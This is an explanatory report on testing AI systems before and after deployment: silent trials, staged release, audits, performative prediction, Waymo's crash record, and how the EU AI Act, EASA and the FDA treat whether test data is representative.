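In a *silent trial*, the system processes live cases but nobody sees its outputs. A hospital might connect a sepsis alarm to its patient records, store every score, and let doctors work as before. Researchers later establish which patients had sepsis and compare this with the scores. This tests the alarm on real records, with their missing blood counts and late entries, without letting its scores influence the diagnoses.

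In the study of Epic's sepsis program by Wong and colleagues, the second version sent alerts while the first ran silently on the same patients. The first version ranked patients by sepsis risk less accurately (AUC 0.65 to 0.84) than the second (0.82 to 0.92). The comparison may slightly favor the second version, because only its alerts were visible and could prompt clinicians to order the cultures and antibiotics that the study required to count a case as sepsis. Running both versions silently would have avoided this problem.

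A silent trial can't show whether doctors would follow the alerts or ignore them. It is also less informative for a system that acts. Driving software can plan its moves while a person drives, but when the software would have braked and the person didn't, nobody knows what the car behind would have done. A silent trial can also harm patients, because doctors get no warning when the program correctly flags someone whose problem they haven't noticed.

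### Staged release and random audits

In a staged release, a developer lets a few people use the system, checks the results, and then extends it to more. If the evidence so far puts the failure rate at no more than $q$, the next $N$ uses should cause at most $qN$ failures on average. After 3,000 silent cases without a failure, $q$ is 0.1% (with 95% confidence), so 1,000 live uses should cause at most one failure on average. If none of those fails, the developer has 4,000 passes, and the next stage can have about 1,330 uses with the same limit on expected failures. Each stage can be a third larger than the last, as long as there are no failures and the conditions stay the same.

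California uses permits to stage the release of driverless cars. According to the California State Assembly, 36 companies have a permit to test with a driver in the car, six have received one to test without a driver, and three have received one to deploy driverless cars. One of the three, Cruise, later lost both its driverless permits. In the year to November 2025, test cars drove more than 9 million miles in the state, nearly half of those miles without a driver.

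After release, the developer can run a *random audit*, in which experts work out the correct output for a random sample of uses without seeing the system's answers. If they find 12 errors in 600 uses, the failure rate is about 2%, with a 95% interval from roughly 1% to 3.5%. The sample has to be drawn from all uses, including those that customers abandoned, or it will have the same bias as the incomplete log described earlier.

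Audits are slow to detect a change in the failure rate. Telling a rate of 2% from one of 4% takes about 760 labeled cases, using the formula that set the number of railway tests and allowing a 5% risk each of a false alarm and a missed change. A company that audits 100 uses a week would need almost eight weeks.

### Why monitoring the inputs isn't enough

Developers can monitor inputs as soon as they arrive, without paying to label them. A program compares this week's inputs with the test inputs and raises an alarm if they differ.

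A program's error rate can rise even when its inputs stay the same. Suppose a program labels patients as having high blood pressure if their reading is above 140, and doctors then lower the limit to 130. If 15% of patients have readings between the two, the program is now wrong about 15% of all patients. A monitor that tracks only the inputs won't detect this, because the readings haven't changed.

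An input monitor can also raise an alarm when the error rate has fallen. Suppose the customer with the dog-and-cat classifier moves its cameras, and the share of cats rises from 57% to 90%. The monitor raises an alarm, but if the accuracy on each animal is unchanged, the error rate has fallen from 9.3% to 6%. Input monitoring is useful for finding a broken camera or a new kind of case, and it can help an auditor decide where to look, but it can't replace the audit.

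### Late, missing and self-confirming labels

Monitoring errors directly requires knowing the correct outputs, which may arrive too late. Suppose a system handles 1,000 cases a day, the correct output for each case takes 90 days to arrive, and the error rate jumps from 1% to 3%. Before the first correct output for a case after the jump arrives, the system will handle 90,000 more cases and make about 1,800 more errors than its developer expects.

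Other labels never become available, such as whether an applicant the lender turned down would have repaid the loan. The system's predictions can also affect the labels. If a lender charges higher interest to people its model rates as risky, the higher payments may cause some of them to default, which makes the predictions appear correct.

The more illness doctors prevent by acting on a program's alarms, the less accurate the program appears. Suppose an alarm flags 100 patients who would all have become seriously ill, and early treatment prevents this in 40 of them. The records will show 60 correct alarms and 40 false ones.

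One remedy is to ignore the system's advice in a small random share of cases. Monedo did this by approving some loans at random, which gave it labels but also bad loans. A hospital that did the same with a sepsis alarm would have to withhold warnings about some patients.

### When a system changes its own cases

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction *performative* if acting on it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Let $\theta$ stand for a model and $D(\theta)$ for the distribution of cases that arises when people use it. The error that matters is then

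$$R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta)}\big[\ell(Z;\theta)\big].$$

Once deployed, a model determines both its answers and the cases that arise. Tests before release use cases that arose under a different model or no model.

Suppose a bank faces two kinds of fraud, stolen cards and fake shops, and 80% of the cases involve stolen cards. Its first detector misses 5% of the stolen cards and 70% of the fake shops, which is 18% of all fraud. Once the bank uses it, stolen cards stop paying off and criminals turn to fake shops, which now make up 60% of the cases. The detector now misses 44% of all fraud, even though the 18% found in testing was accurate for the earlier mix.

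The bank then retrains on the new cases. The second detector misses 40% of the stolen cards and 10% of the fake shops, which is only 22% of the current mix. But when criminals go back to stolen cards and the original mix returns, it misses 34%, and the first detector looks better again.

| Detector | Missed when 80% are stolen cards | Missed when 40% are stolen cards | Missed in actual use |
|---|---|---|---|
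| First | 18% | 44% | 44% |
| Second | 34% | 22% | 34% |
| Third (misses 25% of each kind) | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The third detector would perform best in use, but retraining never leads to it because one of the other two always does better on the latest records.

Perdomo and colleagues call a model *performatively stable* if it is the best one for the cases that its own use produces. They prove that, under certain conditions, repeated retraining reaches such a model, with nearly the lowest possible error. In the example, retraining fails because criminals react so strongly. If fake shops had risen to only 25% of the cases, the first detector would have missed 21% and remained the best of the three, so retraining would have stopped there. The review *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a variant that slows retraining to prevent large jumps between successive models.

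A stable model can still perform poorly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which methods for finding a stable model lead to the one with the highest error in use. The danger is easiest to see with self-fulfilling predictions. If a lender's interest rates cause defaults, its records will keep matching its model's predictions.

A silent trial can't show how people respond to a system's outputs, because they never see them. OpenAI's forecasts from past conversations have the same limit, because people wrote those messages to an older model. Only a real release shows how people respond, and a small first stage may understate their response if, for example, criminals don't bother to adapt to a detector that covers 1% of payments.

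### Driverless cars on city streets

The largest public record of this kind comes from Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service in several American cities. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crash rate with that of human drivers in the same areas. The table shows how many crashes per million miles involved a reported injury, regardless of who was at fault.

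| Area | Miles driven (millions) | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Waymo's overall rate corresponds to about 180 crashes. Given the random error in that count, the rate is between about 0.58 and 0.78. If the human rate is correct, the reduction is between about 79% and 85%.

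An independent study supports the general result. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covers about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Federal rules at the time required companies to report even trivial contacts, while human drivers often don't report a scraped bumper. The researchers therefore read each crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Of 372 crashes, 64 met that standard, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The ratio is 0.32 (95% interval 0.25 to 0.40). For crashes with injuries, it is 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32).

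The two studies use very different human benchmarks. In San Francisco, human drivers had 1.27 injury crashes per million miles according to Teoh and colleagues, and 6.71 according to Waymo. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and dangerous, and adds an estimate of unreported injury crashes. Both adjustments are reasonable, but the fivefold difference between the benchmarks affects the comparison far more than random error does. A fair comparison also requires the human drivers and the cars to have driven in similar conditions, and neither study could adjust for the time of day.

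The results also depend on which human drivers the cars are compared with. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites an analysis, conducted with Waymo's collaboration, of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Injury claims were 92% less frequent than for all drivers and 90% less frequent than for drivers of the newest cars, so better vehicles explain little of the gap. Empty cars may explain more of the difference in injuries, since nearly half of the Waymo cars that crashed in the study by Teoh and colleagues had nobody inside. But according to Waymo, crashes that set off an airbag were also 82% less frequent, and airbags deploy in empty cars too.

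The evidence on deaths is still limited. Teoh and colleagues found none in the 50 million miles they studied, but human drivers would have had only about one fatal crash over that distance. Waymo still considers its 271.3 million miles too few for a separate result on deaths, although that is close to the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed from a car with no fatal crashes. Waymo's total also combines miles driven by many versions of the software.

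Researchers can't calculate such rates for other companies because those companies publish few or no mileage figures. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage figures by comparing types of crash, but this doesn't show how often crashes happen. Even Teoh and colleagues had to rely on Waymo for the mileage. As Lin and colleagues note, the company with the most complete records also has an interest in the result.

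### New cities and freeways

Early results for a city are weak evidence. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3% higher than that of human drivers, based on two crashes in just over half a million miles. With so few crashes, the result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about an eighth of the human rate to almost four times the human rate. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin, and its injury rate there was the lowest of the five areas.

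Waymo's injury rate varied much less between the five areas (0.52 to 0.86) than the human rate did (1.95 to 6.71). This is some evidence that its performance carries over to similar cities. But Waymo chose these cities, none of which gets much snow, and Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to future locations. In May 2026, Waymo suspended its service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather, after some of its cars drove into flooded areas (SFist, 2026). Atlanta has one of the largest reductions in the table, so a good average doesn't rule out a dangerous weakness in rare conditions.

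Freeways are a clearer case because both studies exclude them. Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*, and suspended them in May 2026 because of problems in construction zones. ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026) reports that the company recalled more than 3,800 cars the following month, after its cars had driven into such zones at least 13 times. The recall notice, quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*, gives two possible causes: the software failed to recognize the construction zone, or it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

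Freeway rides later resumed, but the problem came back. On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Six days later, California's motor vehicle department barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety" (quoted in Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five areas that had them. Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026) lists these as the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

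These events show that well over 100 million miles on city streets had not established how Waymo's cars would behave at a closed freeway lane. They are not evidence that the cars crash more often on freeways than people do, and Waymo says it has too few freeway miles to make that comparison.

### Who bears the failures

Live use gives the best evidence, but it can harm people who never agreed to take part in an experiment. Someone who declines to ride in a driverless taxi may still have to walk near one. Teoh and colleagues describe two cases in which pedestrians were hurt. In 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian, and a Cruise car later dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Engineers learned something from the crashes, and both companies' driverless programs ended.

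Evidence gathered before release therefore has to justify first exposing the public to the system. Suppose a company's only evidence is 3,000 test miles without a crash. The crash rate could still be one per 1,000 miles, so the first million miles of service could bring 1,000 crashes, where human drivers would have about four. Promising to monitor the cars closely, or being legally required to, doesn't make that risk acceptable. The company needs other evidence first, such as tests on closed tracks or millions of miles with a trained driver ready to take over. Waymo, for example, says it makes the case that a version is safe enough before releasing it, then uses crash statistics as a check.

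Delaying release also does harm, because human drivers keep killing people in the meantime. Waymo cites a RAND study which found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. This is a good argument against demanding perfection, but it applies only to cars that are already at least slightly safer, and somebody has to show that they are before release.

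## What do regulators and certifiers require?

In many industries, a developer must satisfy a regulator or certifier before selling a system. The European Union's AI Act, European aviation rules, and United States medical device rules each treat the gap between development data and deployment conditions differently.

### Article 10 of the AI Act

The AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those for hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 10*, requires these systems' training, validation and test datasets to be "relevant, sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's intended purpose. The datasets need "appropriate statistical properties", including for the groups of people the system will be used on. They must also reflect the particular features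 of the geographical, contextual, behavioral or functional setting of use. A combination of datasets can meet these requirements.

The article also covers some of the faults described earlier. Developers must document where their data came from and, for personal data, the original purpose of collection. They must state what they assume the data measure, identify gaps, and look for harmful biases, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. A team that used X-rays of children as the healthy examples for a COVID-19 detector would at least have had to document that choice.

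But Article 10 doesn't define "representative". The word could mean that the data includes every kind of case, or that it includes them in the same proportions as in deployment. Article 10 also applies the word to both training and test data, which often need different samples. The test set with 900 cats and 100 dogs contains both animals, so a developer could call it representative and report 94% accuracy for a country where the true figure is 90.7%.

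### Later dates and an unfinished standard

No developer has to comply with Article 10 yet. The high-risk duties were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted that July, postponed them. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The regulation cites delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national authorities. It left the wording on representativeness unchanged.

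Systems already on the market before these dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. If a company has sold one unit of a model by then, it can keep selling others of the same design. It seems that a company could therefore sell an unchanged system to hospitals in a new region, with very different patients, without having to comply. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design has not changed.

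Standards are supposed to turn the Act's general terms into something engineers can check. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission reviews each finished standard and can then list it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities presume that a developer who follows a listed standard complies with the parts of the law it covers. The first such standard, EN 18286, has applied since October 14, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. It covers quality management, meaning how a company organizes its work. The Estonian standards body EVS links it mainly to Article 17.

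The most important standard for Article 10 is prEN 18284, which covers the quality and governance of datasets. According to DIN's project description, *Artificial Intelligence*, the standard will provide metrics and methods for assessing representativeness, and work on it began in September 2024. This standard and another on bias were still under development in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg. A company could therefore follow the finished standard fully and still not know whether its test data are "sufficiently representative".

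### Is the phrase empty?

Nessler and colleagues call the term "sufficiently representative" meaningless for a test set unless testers draw its cases at random, after training, from a well-defined distribution. They complained that the 2023 draft never mentioned random sampling, and the current Article 10 doesn't either. They also objected that the draft required a huge amount of documentation but no testable level of quality.

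The second complaint is less convincing for the final Act. Article 9, on risk management, requires developers to test high-risk systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they define in advance and that suit the intended purpose. A developer therefore has to commit to something like a maximum failure rate. But the developer chooses the threshold, and passing it proves little if the test cases don't resemble the cases the system handles in use.

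There is a good case for flexible wording. A developer can't draw random cases from a use that doesn't exist yet. For a rare disease, the only workable dataset may be small collections combined from several countries, which Article 10 allows. Privacy can also limit what developers collect, and a recital (an explanatory passage) reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya says that the requirement for complete data shouldn't prevent the use of privacy-preserving techniques. The law also covers everything from hiring software to medical scanners, and a fixed sampling rule would suit some of these badly.

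These arguments support flexibility in how developers collect cases, but they don't justify leaving out how the test cases were chosen or which kinds of case had no chance of selection. The dataset standard could require developers to report both for test sets without restricting training data. It will also have to settle questions that aren't purely technical. *Standardised bias?* argues that the Act leaves difficult normative choices about bias to standards bodies. In the experiment with Californian incomes, for example, statistics couldn't determine how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap between groups.

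The same recital lets developers use certified outside services to verify their data governance and the integrity of their datasets. Such a service could correctly certify that a set of hospital records is well kept even if the records come from hospitals unlike those where the system will be used.

### Aviation starts from a prescribed distribution

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed more specific requirements in a 2024 concept paper on machine learning. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, explain the objectives that concern data:

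- DA-04 asks the developer to set requirements for the completeness, representativeness and traceable origin of all training, validation and test data.
- DM-07-2 defines representative data as data sampled according to the distribution prescribed for the system's inputs, and suggests statistical tests for checking this.
- DM-08 asks the developer to confirm that the test data cover the whole operational design domain, with the necessary completeness and representativeness.
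- LM-16 concerns combinations, and expects the tests to cover the possible pairs of parameter values.

This is close to what Nessler and colleagues want, because a developer has to prescribe a distribution before calling data representative. But EASA doesn't specify numerically how closely the data must match that distribution. The AI Act's data rules affect aviation only indirectly. Under the July 2026 regulation, the EU must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new aviation rules for AI safety components.

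### A trial on collision avoidance

Stefani and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center tried out the objectives on two experimental neural networks that help an aircraft avoid another. One outputs advice to climb or descend, and the other outputs advice to turn. The data for each network were 1.97 million rows of measurements from earlier simulations of near-collisions.

For each parameter, such as the difference in altitude, a developer first needs a target distribution. The proposed sources for it, in order of preference, are real flight data, a representative simulation, a physically reasonable assumption, and expert opinion. For this demonstration, the researchers used expert knowledge and engineering assumptions.

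They divided each parameter's range into bins, usually 100, and compared the share of the data in each bin, $t_i$, with the prescribed share, $p_i$. They used two measures, the Kullback-Leibler divergence $D$ and Cramér's $V$:

$$D = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{t_i}, \qquad V = \sqrt{\sum_i \frac{(t_i-p_i)^2}{p_i}} .$$

Both $D$ and $V$ are zero for a perfect match. The researchers rate a parameter "good" or better if $D$ is below 0.15 and $V$ is below 0.20. The "fail" rating starts at 0.50 for $D$ and 0.40 for $V$. These limits are their own proposal. The photographs with 90% cats, compared with the German mix of 57%, would have a $D$ of 0.36 ("poor") and a $V$ of 0.66 ("fail").

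They had first tried the chi-squared test, one of the tests EASA suggests, but it rejected every parameter. With enough data, this test detects differences too small to matter. If a set of photographs has 58.1% cats instead of 57.1%, it passes with 1,000 photographs and fails with 100,000, although the extra cats change the measured accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. The test also assumes that the rows of data are independent, but these rows are successive moments from the same simulated flights.

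A parameter must have data in every bin and a rating of at least "good" on both measures to count as representative. According to the published figures, four of the eight parameters meet these criteria.

| Parameter | Prescribed shape | Bins with data | $D$ | $V$ | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Climb or descend* | | | | | |
| Difference in altitude | Normal | 89.65% | 1.04 | 0.17 | No |
| Own rate of climb or descent | Normal | 64.35% | 1.55 | 0.24 | No |
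| Time to closest approach | Uniform | 100% | 0.0002 | 0.001 | Yes |
| *Turn* | | | | | |
| Distance to the other aircraft | Uniform | 100% | 0.02 | 0.02 | Yes |
| Direction of the other aircraft | Uniform | 99.41% | 1.12 | 0.28 | No |
| Relative heading | Uniform | 95.29% | 1.16 | 0.56 | No |
| Speed of the other aircraft | Uniform | 100% | 0.04 | 0.02 | Yes |
| Time to closest approach | Uniform | 100% | 0.002 | 0.006 | Yes |

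The values of $V$ look too low. When two distributions are close, $V$ is roughly $\sqrt{2D}$, so a $D$ of 0.0236 for the distance to the other aircraft implies a $V$ of about 0.22, ten times the published 0.021. The paper's discussion mentions a further adjustment for the number of bins, which isn't in its formula and would explain the difference. Without that adjustment, the distance would be rated only "moderate" and would fail.

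A parameter can fail even when the data are sound. Most of the simulated encounters had an altitude difference of less than 500 feet, while the prescribed distribution spread them across 2,800 feet in each direction. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that real encounters also concentrate at small differences, so the failure partly reflects a poor choice of target. Similarly, matching an assumed distribution shows nothing about real air traffic unless the assumption is right.

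The developer also decides what the domain includes. In this study's vertical scenarios, the other aircraft never climbs or descends, because the earlier simulations contained no such cases. That simplification is fair for a demonstration, but in a real certification it would make the data look representative by excluding the cases they lack. Those cases could still occur in operation, because airlines can't control whether other aircraft climb or descend.

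### What checking each parameter misses

As with fog and a low sun on the railway, every single frequency can be right while the combinations are wrong. Stefani and colleagues leave the joint distribution out of this study and treat the coverage of pairs in separate work. Even perfect pairs aren't enough. Suppose a test set consists of four kinds of encounter in equal numbers:

| Encounter | Close in altitude | Little time left | Head-on |
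|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | No | No |
| B | No | Yes | Yes |
| C | Yes | No | Yes |
| D | Yes | Yes | No |

Each of the three conditions holds in half of the test cases, and each possible pair of answers for any two conditions appears in a quarter. These frequencies are correct if the conditions are independent in real traffic. But the test contains only four of the eight possible combinations of all three, so half of real encounters would be of a kind it never included. One of the missing kinds is probably the most dangerous, an aircraft approaching head-on at a similar altitude with little time left.

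The check also covers only inputs, so a developer needs a separate test of whether the networks gave good advice. Data can match the prescribed frequencies without being a random sample, since somebody could fill every bin with the right number of easy encounters.

### Medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) starts from a device's *intended use*, the manufacturer's statement of what the device is for and which patients it is for (the *intended-use population*). Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the manufacturer shows that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. That older device may itself have had little testing across different hospitals.

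Draft FDA guidance from January 2025 recommends that manufacturers describe where their data came from, show that the test data represent the population the product is intended for, keep the test data separate from the development data, and report results for relevant subgroups. FDA guidance is not legally binding, but a manufacturer that ignores it risks questions and delay.

The public has often learned little about who was in the tests. Muralidharan and colleagues (2024) examined the FDA's public summaries for 692 AI devices authorized from 1995 to 2023. Only 3.6% reported the race or ethnicity of the people tested, and 81.6% didn't report their ages. In an earlier review of 130 devices, Wu and colleagues (2021) found that 93 had no publicly reported evaluation at more than one site. Manufacturers may have given the FDA more than the summaries include, and both counts predate the 2025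 guidance. Still, a hospital that wants to compare its own patients with those in the test usually has only the public information.

American law deals more directly with software that changes after approval. Since December 2022, US manufacturers have been able to submit a *predetermined change control plan* with a medical device, describing the planned changes, how they will be made and tested, and their likely effects. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Nessler and colleagues distinguish *locked* systems, which change only when the developer releases a new version, from *updated* systems, which are retrained too often to repeat the full assessment, and from systems that adapt on their own. They point out that any update can make a system worse, and that only a new valid test can show whether it has.

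The value of such a plan as proof depends on its test cases. Reused test sets and repeated attempts cause the problems described earlier, so a sound plan needs a supply of new cases from current patients and a rule for what happens after a failed test.

After a device is sold, its manufacturer must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA. These reports can reveal a dangerous fault but, like the crash reports for automated cars, they can't give a failure rate. Some errors also go unreported, since a missed tumor may look like an ordinary late diagnosis. The FDA can order follow-up studies for some devices, but it doesn't routinely require the random audits described in the previous section. The EU's July 2026 regulation dropped a planned compulsory template for monitoring high-risk systems. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by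 September 2, 2027.

### What developers must prove and what they may assume

| Rules | The developer has to show | The developer can largely assume |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 10 (not yet in application) | Documented data practices, and data "sufficiently representative" for the purpose and setting | What "sufficiently" means, until a standard defines it |
| EASA's proposed objectives | Data that match a prescribed distribution and cover the domain | That the prescribed distribution matches real traffic, if experts justify it |
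| US medical device rules | Adequate performance for the intended use, often by comparison with an older device | That results from the test sites carry over to other hospitals |

EASA's approach makes the assumption easiest to challenge because the developer has to write down the distribution. An outsider could compare the prescribed altitudes with radar records and find the mistake. Under Article 10, an outsider would first have to argue about what the developer meant by "representative". In the American system, the intended-use population is public, but a hospital often can't find out how the tested patients differed from it.

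None of these rules sets a general requirement to sample real uses at random before release. The omission is understandable for products that don't exist yet, but harder to justify once thousands of customers are using them.
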